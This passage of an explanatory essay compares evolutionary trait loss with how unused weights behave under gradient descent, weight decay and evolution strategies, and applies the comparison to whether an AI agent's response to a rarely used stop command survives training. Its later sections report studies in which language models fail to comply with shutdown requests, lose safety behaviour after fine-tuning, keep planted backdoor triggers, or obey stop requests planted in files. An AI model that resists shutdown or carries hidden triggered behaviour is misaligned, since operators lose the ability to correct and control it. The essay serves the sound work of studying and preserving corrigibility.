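Genome studies face the same difficulty. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Richards and colleagues report signs of selection in genes associated with eyes, pigment and sleep across several caves, but not in surface fish. This supports a role for selection, but it doesn't show whether selection favoured a variant because it saved energy or because of another effect of the same gene. Of the 2,433 genes in the regions they identified, only two showed signs of selection in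 all three caves and in neither surface population, and both were in regions associated with sleep or feeding.

### Bacteria that live on one sugar

Biologists can watch bacteria lose unused abilities in the laboratory. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. The original bacteria could grow on many other nutrients, an ability their descendants no longer use.

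Some of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. If mutation accumulation causes the losses, these populations should have more of them. If the losses are instead side effects of mutations that help the bacteria grow on glucose, most should occur early, when they are adapting fastest, and the mutation rate should matter less.

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski made this comparison in 2000, after 20,000 generations. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, they found that many losses came soon after the bacteria began to adapt to glucose, and that the populations with high mutation rates had not lost more than the others. Both results supported trade-offs as the explanation for the losses.

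Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation*, concluded the opposite, that neutral mutations had caused most of the specialisation. They measured growth differently and tested a broader range of nutrients. By 50,000 generations, the populations with high mutation rates had lost more of their ability to grow on other nutrients. Leiby and Marx also concluded that the bacteria had improved on some nutrients they never received.

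The later result is stronger evidence about long-term loss, because mutation accumulation is slow and might not be visible after 20,000 generations. It doesn't rule out trade-offs in the early losses. The studies also used different methods, so time may not account for the whole difference between their results.

Here, *trade-off* covers any mutation that helps growth on glucose and harms growth on something else, whether by saving the energy an unused pathway would consume or through an unrelated side effect. The experiments therefore compare mutation accumulation with the other two causes together, and don't measure the role of energy saving on its own.

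Over the first 2,000 generations, the bacterial populations improved on other nutrients more often than they got worse, although we might expect them to lose unused abilities quickly if saving that cost were a strong advantage. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on these experiments, recalls that a colleague of its author expected such rapid losses. A test of one early strain found 171 relative gains in its ability to respire different substances and only 32 losses. Pleiotropy, which can destroy unused abilities, may also have protected some of them here. Some pathways for breaking down nutrients share chemical steps with the pathways that build new cells, so selection for growth on glucose preserves them.

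New mutations that help growth on one nutrient but harm it on another also seem to be uncommon. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) examined 80 single mutations that had arisen in *E. coli* under weak selection. About 46% affected growth on more than one nutrient, but only 11% had opposite effects on different nutrients. This makes widespread trade-offs less likely, although a few such mutations could matter a lot if selection made them common.

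### Losing the ability to make vitamin C

Most vertebrates make their own vitamin C from glucose, but humans, monkeys, apes, guinea pigs, and some species of bats, birds and fish can't. Drouin, Godin and Pagé (2011), in *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates*, review these losses and find that, in every case studied so far, mutations had disabled the same gene, *GLO* (also called *GULO*), which codes for the enzyme that carries out the last step. *Vitamin C: From Self-Sufficiency to Dietary Dependence* dates the loss to about 61 million years ago in the primate group that includes humans and 14 million years ago in guinea pigs.

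Losing a gene needed to make vitamin C does not obviously save energy the way losing an eye does. Animals still need the vitamin, but losing the gene does little harm if they get enough from food. *Conservation of a Chromosome 8 Inversion and Exon Mutations Confirm Common Gulonolactone Oxidase Gene Evolution Among Primates*, a study of the gene in living primates and Neanderthals, describes the loss as neutral for animals with enough in their diet. It attributes later changes in the disabled gene to mutation and drift.

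Pleiotropy helps to explain why the same gene fails each time. According to Drouin and colleagues, losing *GLO* affects only the production of vitamin C. Damage to an earlier step could disrupt other products that the animal needs, so selection would probably remove such mutations. *GLO* is unprotected because it lacks other effects, whereas in the hedgehog explanation a gene's other effects help to destroy an organ.

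The loss of vitamin C synthesis is hard to reconcile with step 3. Saving energy is a plausible cause of eye loss in cave fish, and some form of selection was probably needed where sighted migrants kept arriving. But animals can also lose a function because selection no longer removes random mutations that damage its genes, or because a useful change elsewhere has a harmful side effect. Step 3 should therefore say that saving energy is one cause of trait loss and can speed it up, but that traits can be lost without it.

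## When does the comparison with evolution mislead?

According to step 4 of the argument against removal, the comparison with evolution misleads wherever a network pays no cost for what it keeps. But animals can also lose traits that cost them almost nothing, so a missing cost can't be the whole difference. To find the rest of it, we can match each cause of trait loss with its closest counterpart in training:

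| Cause of loss in evolution | Closest counterpart in training | Effect on a silent input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy cost of the organ | Weight decay | Shrinks its weights |
| Pleiotropy | Shared hidden units | Can change the response to it, but not its weights |
| Mutation accumulation | Training noise | Doesn't move its weights |

Natural selection also has a counterpart, the task loss. Selection stops preserving the genes for an organ once the organ is useless, and the task loss likewise has zero gradient with respect to the weights of a silent input. The causes in the table determine what happens after that.

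### Energy cost and weight decay

Energy demands in evolution and weight decay in training both put steady pressure on a structure, used or not. A useful structure survives because its benefit opposes that pressure. However, the pressure on an organ depends on the energy it consumes, while weight decay depends only on the size of a weight. A silent input with a weight of 0.7 requires the same multiplication as one with a weight of zero, so keeping it uses no extra computation.

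A penalty on activity might seem closer to metabolism. Suppose a designer adds the squared outputs of the hidden units to the loss. If the second input is always zero, a unit's output is

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2\cdot 0 + b),$$

which doesn't depend on $w_2$. The penalty therefore has no slope on that weight and never changes it. An eye is different because it keeps using energy in the dark. A designer who copied energy cost literally would leave silent inputs in place, and only a penalty on the weights themselves would remove them.

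Very small disadvantages have little effect in evolution because chance partly decides which animals breed. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection if the disadvantage is smaller than about 1 divided by twice the population size, or 0.05% in a population of 1,000 fish. Weight decay has no such threshold, so if training lasts long enough, even very weak decay removes a weight that doesn't affect the output.

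In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks in a computer simulation and found that the networks became modular once the simulation penalised connections. Modular networks have groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The penalty on connections was explicit, like weight decay, so the result doesn't suggest that a network without one would shed its unneeded connections.

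### Pleiotropy and shared hidden units

Pleiotropy resembles shared hidden units more closely, because a change that helps one function can harm another that depends on the same gene or unit.

An unused function can also survive because it shares parts with one still in use. Lenski's bacteria kept some unused pathways that had chemical steps in common with pathways they needed for growth. In a network, if a silent input feeds a hidden unit that still processes useful inputs, the task loss keeps that unit connected to the output, so the network keeps some response to the silent input.

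The forum comment that likens vestigial organs to catastrophic forgetting is therefore partly right. A species can lose an organ, and a network can lose an ability, when a new environment or task changes something the old function also used. But unlike the loss of an organ, catastrophic forgetting requires new learning.

Suppose a network that can do tasks A and B already does B perfectly, and then trains on B alone. There is no error, so every gradient is zero and the network keeps its ability to do A indefinitely. By contrast, a population of fish already perfectly adapted to its cave would eventually go blind, because mutations would continue to damage the genes for their eyes and selection would no longer remove those mutations.

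### Mutation and training noise

Mutation alters genes whether or not the animal uses them, but noise from mini-batches or targets never changes the weights on an input that is always zero.

Mutation also has a direction. Most mutations that change what a gene does make it work less well, because there are many more ways to break a gene than to repair it. Suppose mutation breaks a working copy with probability $u$ per generation and repairs a broken one with probability $v$. Without selection, the share of working copies eventually settles at

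$$\frac{v}{u+v}.$$

If breaking a copy is 100 times as likely as repairing it, only about 1% of copies will still work.

Evolution can therefore eliminate a trait even when nothing penalises keeping it, whereas plain gradient descent has no equivalent way to remove an unused input. This difference is a better reason to distrust the comparison than the lack of an energy penalty in gradient descent.

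Even without a penalty, a network may lose an unused response, because interference can destroy it. The comparison with evolution misleads when nothing disturbs the response, whether a penalty, interference or something else.

We could imitate mutation accumulation in a network by giving every weight a 1 in 10,000 chance of being set to zero at each training step, and undoing any deletion that raised the loss. After 10,000 steps, about 63% of the weights on silent inputs would be zero, and the useful weights would remain. This procedure adds no penalty to the loss, but unlike gradient descent, it changes weights without regard to their gradients.

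### Training a network by mutation

Some training methods change weights at random. The simplest method changes every weight by a small random amount, measures the loss, and keeps or undoes the whole change.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a version that always keeps a change that lowers the loss. It sometimes keeps one that raises the loss, with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, where $\Delta L$ is the increase and $\beta$ sets how strict the rule is. They prove that, for small mutations, each weight follows

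$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \text{noise},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the mutations and the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$ per step. The first term is gradient descent, although the procedure never calculates a gradient. The noise averages to zero over many runs, so the average run is equivalent to gradient descent. The proof applies to networks of any design.

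For a silent input, that average is misleading. The slope on its weight is zero, so if the weight starts at 0.7, its average over many runs stays at 0.7, as it would under plain gradient descent. But in any single run the weight takes random steps, and its typical distance from the start after $T$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, which is 1 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps. One run might end at 1.5 and another at −0.4.

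The silent weight moves because the procedure keeps or undoes all the mutations together, so when it keeps a helpful change to one weight, it also keeps the random changes to the others. Biologists call a similar effect *hitchhiking*, in which a gene variant spreads because it is near a beneficial one on the same chromosome.

Oly Sourbut, who has written about the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent, proves a related result for a simplified model of natural selection. He assumes that:

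- the function that determines fitness never changes;
- the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are vanishingly small;
- each parent has two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent;
- individuals don't exchange genes.

Under Sourbut's original assumptions, the average change from one generation to the next follows the fitness gradient. He also sketches a version for larger populations that mix their genes freely. He acknowledges that none of the original assumptions is entirely true of real natural selection.

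For unused traits, the assumptions about mutation matter most. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, they don't tend to cause damage, and if they are vanishingly small, no single mutation can disable a gene. Sourbut points out that without the symmetry, natural selection behaves like a biased form of stochastic gradient descent. An unused gene has no fitness gradient, so the only consistent push on it is this bias towards loss. His equivalence therefore leaves out the process that destroys unused genes.

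Another objection to calling SGD and evolution equivalent is that their noise has different distributions. This might not matter much for weights in use, but it is crucial for a silent input, where SGD adds no noise but mutation still does.

### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies*, or ES, train larger networks by averaging over many mutated copies. At each step, the procedure makes $n$ copies of the network, adds random numbers to all the weights in each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It standardises the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Each weight then changes by

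$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the standardised score of copy $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random number that set this weight's mutation in that copy, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The random numbers have an average of zero and a variance of 1. If copies with a higher value of this weight tend to score better, the weight goes up.

If the weight doesn't affect the scores, $z_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are unrelated and their products average to zero. The squares of the standardised scores add up to $n$, so the variance of $\Delta w$ is

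$$\frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\cdot n = \frac{\alpha^2}{n}.$$

The weight therefore takes random steps of about $\alpha/\sqrt n$, and after $T$ steps its typical distance from the start is

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, 100 copies and 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of a silent weight's total change is 0.1. A weight that started at 0.7 would end between 0.6 and 0.8 about two times in three.

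The weight drifts, but nothing pushes it toward zero, and its average square rises slightly, from 0.49 to 0.50. Genes are different because most damage to a gene leaves it doing nothing, whereas zero is just one of the many values a drifting weight can pass through.

Drift can also take a long time to ruin a response that depends on many weights. Suppose a silent input feeds 100 linear hidden units with a weight of 0.1 each, and each unit's outgoing weight is also 0.1. Switching the input on changes the output by 1. If each incoming weight drifts by about 0.1, as much as its own size, while the outgoing weights stay fixed, the random changes mostly cancel and the response typically changes by only 0.1. With the settings above, the typical change would take about a million steps to reach 1. By then the response would be unpredictable, but it would rarely be close to zero.

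Adding weight decay to ES would pull the silent weight towards zero, but the random steps would keep pushing it away. If decay removes a share $\kappa$ of the weight at each step, the two balance when the weight's typical size is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2\kappa n}}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.0001$ and the other settings unchanged, this is about 0.07. Under gradient descent with the same decay, the weight would keep shrinking.

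### How far do language models drift?

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured this drift in language models and compared ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common gradient-based form of on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained a four-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading questions in turn, with 200 examples of each. ES used 30 copies, a step size of 0.00075 and 100 steps per task.

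If no weight affected the scores, the length of the total change to all $d$ weights would be about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Td}{n}}.$$

For four billion weights, this gives about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore a random walk, even though the model learned the tasks. The main exceptions were the weights in the normalisation layers, which set the scale of the network's activity.

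GRPO moved the model by only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth, though the two methods achieved broadly similar accuracy on the tasks. About 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES. Some of those weights may still have had a gradient, because GRPO's learning rate was also 0.00001 and would have kept many changes small. But the comparison agrees with the analysis by Hoy and colleagues, in which gradient descent doesn't move along directions that don't affect the loss, while ES keeps moving along them.

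A single weight typically drifted by only 0.0014 after 100 steps. By extrapolation, it would need about 26 million steps to drift by 0.7. Like short fine-tuning with weight decay, a short run of ES therefore barely changes a large silent weight.

Random training noise has a proportionally much larger effect on weights that are already near zero. Weight decay had shrunk the input rows of some unused tokens in OLMoE to a norm of about $3\times10^{-12}$. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used, 100 steps of ES would raise the norm of such a row, which has 2,048 weights, to about 0.06. The noise can therefore partly undo the removal of an input.

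### Does the drift cause forgetting?

A change that doesn't affect the training task can still affect other abilities. If it does, evolution strategies (ES) would resemble mutation accumulation more closely than gradient descent does, because random changes would gradually damage abilities that the training task doesn't require.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report damage of this kind in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 arithmetic puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With ES, the model had nearly reached its best puzzle score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO.

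The damage could have continued because of how ES standardises scores. When the copies all do about equally well, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain, including those due to chance. The random steps then stay as long as before, even though little is left to learn. Under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink as the error does.

Hoy and colleagues found that training on all four tasks with ES lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. They repeated the experiment once with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both methods first raised its accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles to about 37%. After the model had trained on the other three tasks, its accuracy on the puzzles was 20% with ES and 40%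 with GRPO.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the conclusion that drift causes forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and another model on a harder set. ES again moved the models much further than GRPO did, but the models largely kept their other abilities. Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to a small training set.

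They also restored weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed least. They could restore most of them before accuracy on the training task fell noticeably. This confirms that most of the drift didn't matter for that task, but the test doesn't show whether it affected anything else.

| Study | ES movement relative to GRPO | Effect of ES on other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
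| Abdi and colleagues | about 1,000 times | HellaSwag accuracy down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen model | 87 to 107 times | MMLU down 3.7 points, instruction following up 2.2 |
| Ba and colleagues, models trained on GSM8K | 41 to 44 times | average on five other tasks between 0.5 points down and 1.5 up |

The last row uses accuracy on a single attempt. Ba and colleagues' claim that ES preserved other abilities better than GRPO depends on a more lenient measure, which counts a question as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. On a single attempt, GRPO improved the average on the other tasks more than ES did in all three models. Still, the changes under ES were small, which is good evidence that a large drift doesn't have to cause much forgetting.

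Overfitting may explain part of the damage in the other two studies, since both used only 200 examples per task, but drift probably contributed. Hoy and colleagues also moved a model's weights in random directions, without any training, and its scores on general tests fell much as they did along the direction ES had taken. Random movement can evidently do harm by itself if it goes far enough. A model may tolerate some drift before it gets worse, in which case the number of steps and the step size would matter.

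### Do both processes compress what they learn?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that evolution and gradient descent both tend to compress information. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Suppose one kind of solution works as long as $M$ of the network's $N$ weights have the right values, and the other $N - M$ can take any value. The smaller $M$ is, the more combinations of weights give a solution of that kind. Wentworth expects a search by small steps to be more likely to find the kind of solution that more combinations of weights produce.

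If a hidden unit with 784 inputs has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights and bias can have any values without affecting the output. Fixing that one weight therefore leaves 785 other parameters free. Solutions that ignore the unit may be much more common than solutions that need it to do something specific.

Critics replied that evolution is also subject to harmful mutations. A mutation at any site that a trait depends on can damage the trait, so a trait that depends on ten times as many sites is exposed to about ten times as many harmful mutations. This favours traits that depend on fewer sites, and plain gradient descent has no equivalent pressure.

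Wentworth accepted that this burden exists but doubted that it limits how much information a genome can hold. In his view, each gene only has to be useful enough to outweigh the damage to itself, however many other genes there are. Another critic answered that all genes share a limited amount of selection. If each individual has four offspring and one survives, selection supplies at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information per generation to correct errors in the whole genome.

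Neither Wentworth's argument nor the burden of mutation implies that unused parts disappear. DNA that no trait depends on needs no protection from mutation, so it adds nothing to the burden and can stay in the genome. For example, human DNA still contains the gene for making vitamin C, which mutation disabled but did not delete. This resembles functional removal without structural removal.

Wentworth's argument gives no reason to expect the weight on a silent input to be zero, because every value of that weight fits the training data equally well. If we picked a solution at random, with this weight distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the weight would have only a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero. Most solutions would therefore respond to the silent input if it switched on.

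Plain gradient descent doesn't pick solutions at random. It never changes the silent weight, so that weight keeps its starting value however many solutions have other values. The number of solutions could still influence which kind of solution a network reaches from a random starting point, and which hidden units it ignores.

Mutation and evolution strategies do change the silent weight, so they can explore the free directions. Wentworth's argument fits them better than it fits gradient descent, but it predicts drift through the available values rather than removal.

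### When is evolution good evidence about networks?

People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems, often point to how quickly human abilities grew compared with the pace of evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities took off because culture began to pass on what each generation had learned, most of which had previously been lost at death. Developers don't train AI systems by repeatedly discarding nearly all of what the systems have learned, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap.

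His general rule is that an outcome in evolution is no evidence about AI if we understand what caused it and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development. He compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

Under Pope's rule, whether a lost organ is evidence about networks depends on how it was lost. Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to mutation accumulation, so a trait lost that way is no evidence that a network will drop a silent input. It does have a counterpart to pleiotropy, so a trait lost as a side effect of adaptation is a reason to check for interference. The blindness of cave fish is hard to use as evidence because biologists disagree about how much each mechanism contributed to it.

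Pope's rule also limits how useful the analogy is even when the analogy holds. To know that a mechanism carries over from evolution, we have to know how the network trains, and by then we can often calculate or measure what will happen directly. Evolution is most helpful for suggesting what to look for, such as a shared unit that affects an unused response when it changes.

The comparison with evolution gives good predictions when a network trains for a long time with weight decay, as OLMoE did. It works less well for inputs that are rare but useful, since weight decay can remove those too.

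The comparison with evolution also works fairly well for networks that keep training on changing tasks, but it predicts the loss of an old skill more reliably than what replaces it. A fish that loses its eyes becomes blind, but a network that loses an old skill may respond to the old input more strongly than before, or in the opposite way.

The comparison predicts badly when fine-tuning is short or there is no weight decay, unless interference disrupts the response. It is least reliable for a silent input in a network without weight decay, because the input's weights stay essentially unchanged however long training continues, whereas the fish's eye genes accumulate damage for as long as the population stays in the dark.

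## What does this mean for rarely used signals such as a stop command?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want some unused responses to last. For example, an agent should obey a stop command after training even if operators hardly ever gave one during training. They want other unused responses to disappear, such as logic that is inactive during training but later causes harm on an unusual input.

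If neither a stop command nor an unusual input occurs in training, the model's responses to them don't affect the loss, so the loss neither preserves nor removes those responses. Weight decay can still shrink both, and interference from training on other inputs can change them.

### Penalising parts that training never exercises

In the forum post *Training Trace Priors*, Adam Jermyn proposes an explicit penalty on parts of a model that are never used during training. A *trace* here is a record of what each part of the model did during training, and a *prior* is a preference for some models over others, apart from how well they do the task.

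The simplest form of the prior applies to a circuit of logic gates that each output 0 or 1. It penalises any gate that gives the same output on every training example. A constant could replace such a gate without changing anything in training, and nobody has seen what the circuit does when the gate switches.

Jermyn's first version penalised gates with low entropy. Entropy is 1 bit for a gate that is on half the time, 0.08 bits for one that is on 1% of the time and zero for a constant one. This also penalises useful logic for rare events, such as a separate dog circuit in a classifier that sees far more cats than dogs. His revised version only requires each gate to have produced both outputs some minimum number of times.

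If a stop command never came up in training, the gate that detects it would always output 0. Both versions would then penalise that gate as much as one that triggers something harmful. But under the revised version, the penalty disappears once developers have issued enough stop commands in training.

One commenter pointed out that a new neural network starts with random activity, so a strict rule about how often each unit is active could interfere with ordinary learning. Jermyn agreed that a prior that works well for logic gates can work badly as a penalty on a neural network. Another commenter doubted that harmful behaviour requires parts that were idle in training. A model that has only seen sums like 1 + 3 and 2 + 5 may answer 10 + 2 with the same method, and harmful behaviour on a new input could likewise come from parts that training used constantly.

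Another commenter asked whether weight decay already helps remove unused weights, since no gradient counteracts the decay. Jermyn liked the idea but replied that logic can be active on some inputs and not on others. Weights that help with the task some of the time still get gradients, so decay doesn't remove them. The commenter doubted that training would produce unwanted logic of this kind, since decay also penalises any extra weights that logic needs.

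A long training run with weight decay can shrink unused weights almost to zero, as it did in OLMoE, but an unwanted response may depend entirely on weights that the model uses for something else.

### Penalties on depth, and goals that decay might erode

A follow-up post compares trace priors with a penalty on *depth*, the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit. The two sometimes have the same effect. Suppose a circuit simulates particles that interact in pairs, and only some of the possible pairs interact in training. Both penalties favour a circuit that leaves out the other pairs.

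The depth penalty and the trace prior differ when a calculation with a constant result isn't on the longest path. A circuit of depth 10 can contain a constant calculation of depth 9 without increasing the depth penalty, whereas the trace prior would favour replacing that calculation with a constant. The depth penalty also favours looking up memorised answers, because that is faster than working them out, while the trace prior doesn't penalise calculations for being long. So if nobody orders a stop in training, the trace prior always penalises the check for a stop command, while the depth penalty does so only if the check lengthens the longest path.

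Weight decay might also affect a model's goals, as well as its response to a particular signal. A forum commenter argued that decay should push a model towards simpler internal structure wherever this doesn't raise the training loss. Harmful goals would then drift towards simpler ones, but so would the goals developers wanted. A model that started with the intended goal could end up with a crude substitute that produces the same behaviour in training.

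*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers some theory for this. It considers several circuits that give identical outputs on the training data and shows that weight decay favours the ones that need smaller weights. How strongly it does so depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose one circuit needs weights twice as large as another's for the same output. If output is proportional to the weights, the weight decay penalty is lowest when the circuit with smaller weights produces 80% of the combined output and the other produces 20%. If output grows faster than the square of the weights, as in a chain of three or more layers, the penalty is lowest when the circuit with smaller weights produces all of it.

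The theorem is about the size of weights, though, and nobody knows whether a model's goals correspond to separate circuits, or whether the goal people want would require larger weights than the alternative. The worry about goals is reasonable but much more speculative than the calculation for a silent input.

### One stop signal under four kinds of training

Suppose an agent computes a halting score and stops when it exceeds 0.5. Input F switches on when the agent has finished its task, and input S when an operator orders it to stop. Both feed one hidden unit:

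$$\text{score} = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_F x_F + w_S x_S).$$

Earlier training used both inputs and left all three weights at 1, so either input alone gives a score of 1. From now on, nobody orders a stop. F is on in half the examples, and the loss is half the squared error. The table shows what happens to the silent input S:

| Further training | Learning rate | Steps | Final weight $w_S$ | Score for a stop command |
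| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent, same task | 0.01 | any number | 1 | 1 |
| Long training with decay ($\lambda = 0.1$), same task | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Short fine-tuning with decay ($\lambda = 0.1$), same task | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Continued training on other tasks, no decay | 0.01 | 9,900 | 1 | 0.1 |

With plain gradient descent on the same task, there is no error left to correct, so nothing changes.

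Under long training with decay, the score for a stop command falls below 0.5 after about 580 steps, and the agent no longer obeys the operator's command. Its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal this, because the loss keeps $v$ and $w_F$ at about 0.89. The score for a finished task is therefore still 0.8, and the agent still halts at the right time.

Short fine-tuning gives decay too little time to matter, as with other unused weights.

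In the last row, the new tasks require the agent to start another job whenever it finishes one, so the target for F is now 0. Gradient descent shrinks $v$ and $w_F$ together. After 300 steps, the stop command gives a score of only 0.5, although its own weight hasn't changed. As in the earlier examples of interference, other targets for F could leave the response to the stop command intact or strengthen it.

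Operators usually write a real stop command in ordinary words. Unlike S, these words occur throughout the training text, so the weights that process them still get gradients. Only the combination of words and situation is rare. A reserved token that means "stop" would be much closer to a silent input.

Nobody appears to have taken a stop signal that is absent from training and tracked it through all four regimes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, and measured 15 aspects of behaviour before and after. These included *corrigibility* (accepting correction or shutdown from authorised operators) and the wish to avoid being switched off.

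Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 5 percentage points on average, with the largest effects in safety and in the group of measures that includes corrigibility. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks changed them by 1.5 points. Weight decay can't explain this, because with the settings used for mathematics, an unused weight would have lost less than 0.01% of its size. Interference is a much better explanation, and scores rose about as often as they fell, as we would expect from it.

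The test is limited because the models answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown, which is different from stopping in the middle of a job. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one training run. The evaluation table marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better, which conflicts with the definition of corrigibility. The sizes of the changes are therefore more informative than the labels "improved" and "worse".

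### Including the signal in training

The example suggests using the signal in training, testing the response to it after every training stage, and checking which weights are subject to weight decay. These are inferences from a very small network, but some recent studies test parts of them.

If the stop command appears in training with the right target, its weight has a gradient, and changes that would break the response increase the loss. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a simple demonstration with small agents trained by reinforcement learning. Agents that earned an extra reward for accepting a shutdown signal learned to accept it, while those trained in other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time.

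Occasional stop examples may not be enough to preserve the response to S. In the example with long decay, S would have to be on in about 10% of the training examples for its score to stay above 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.01$, about 0.9% would be enough. Giving each stop example more weight in the loss would have the same effect as showing it more often. Training with Adam would probably require fewer examples, because Adam enlarges small gradients.

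Using the signal in one stage of training doesn't protect it in the next. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on harmless data. They found that stock refusals, which hardly depend on the request, are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Responses tailored to each request lasted longer, but the improvement was modest. In Mistral-7B, tailored responses did best of nine variants, and the share of harmful answers still rose from 11% to 70% after the further training.

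Replay in every stage works better, but it has a drawback. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. Without replay, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before, whatever the order of the tasks. They used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so decay of the old weights can't have been the cause.

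They then mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. Training on the correct answers to the safety examples left Mistral's compliance with harmful requests 51 percentage points below its original level. It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous by 53 points. When they instead trained the model to match its original output scores on the same 500 examples, compliance fell by only 5 points and mistaken refusals rose by 5.

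A stop command could have the same problem, because an agent that has practised stopping too often might stop for anyone. Matching the model's original outputs seems safer if it already responds properly to the command, but would preserve the fault if it doesn't.

A developer who has reserved a token for stopping can also start using it late. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) describes a family of small language models whose developers gave 19 little-used tokens new meanings as control markers. The model began to recognise the new structure after a handful of training steps.

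### Testing after every stage

A test before an update is weak evidence of how the model will behave after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows this with a model deliberately trained to be fragile. Its safety score was good before fine-tuning on harmless data, then dropped sharply and stayed low for hundreds of steps. An ordinary model may be less fragile, but a test of its answers can't establish that.

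*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) already follows this approach, measuring safety after pretraining, after instruction training and after fine-tuning on mathematics. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators also look at behaviour during training runs, because a problem visible halfway through may not show in the final model.

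*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for stop commands that developers could repeat at each stage. The test takes a recording of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop and records what the model does next. The model can check a signature to confirm that the request is genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven current models, the average rate of failure to comply ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three collections of programming and computer tasks. Individual results varied more widely, with Qwen 3.8 27B failing to comply in 0.9% of tests on one collection and 11.7% on another.

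A good test should also include stop requests that the agent ought to ignore. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

Inspecting the weights can't replace these tests. In the example, $w_S$ was still exactly 1 after other training had ruined the response. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where fine-tuning could bring back the behaviour a model had before its weights were edited, even though the edit remained in place.

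The same caution applies to responses that people want to remove. *From Dormant to Deleted* studied image classifiers after procedures meant to make them forget certain training examples. Accuracy on those examples dropped to about 50%, but further training on only the other examples brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten examples stayed at 50% after the same training, so the procedures had hidden the knowledge without deleting it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that later fine-tuning may erase, weaken or preserve a deliberately planted response to a rare trigger.

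### Knowing what decay applies to

Two developers who both report a weight decay of 0.1 may treat an unused stop token very differently if only one of them exempts the input table from decay, as OLMo 2's developers did. An exemption also protects unwanted responses, and it doesn't protect any response against changes in later layers.

The way weight decay enters the optimiser also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained a language model with 30 million weights and found that an L2 penalty inside Adam left 24% of the hidden units in its feed-forward layers nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW. The study didn't track rare signals, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives developers a reason to repeat the stop test if they change the optimiser between training stages.

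### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

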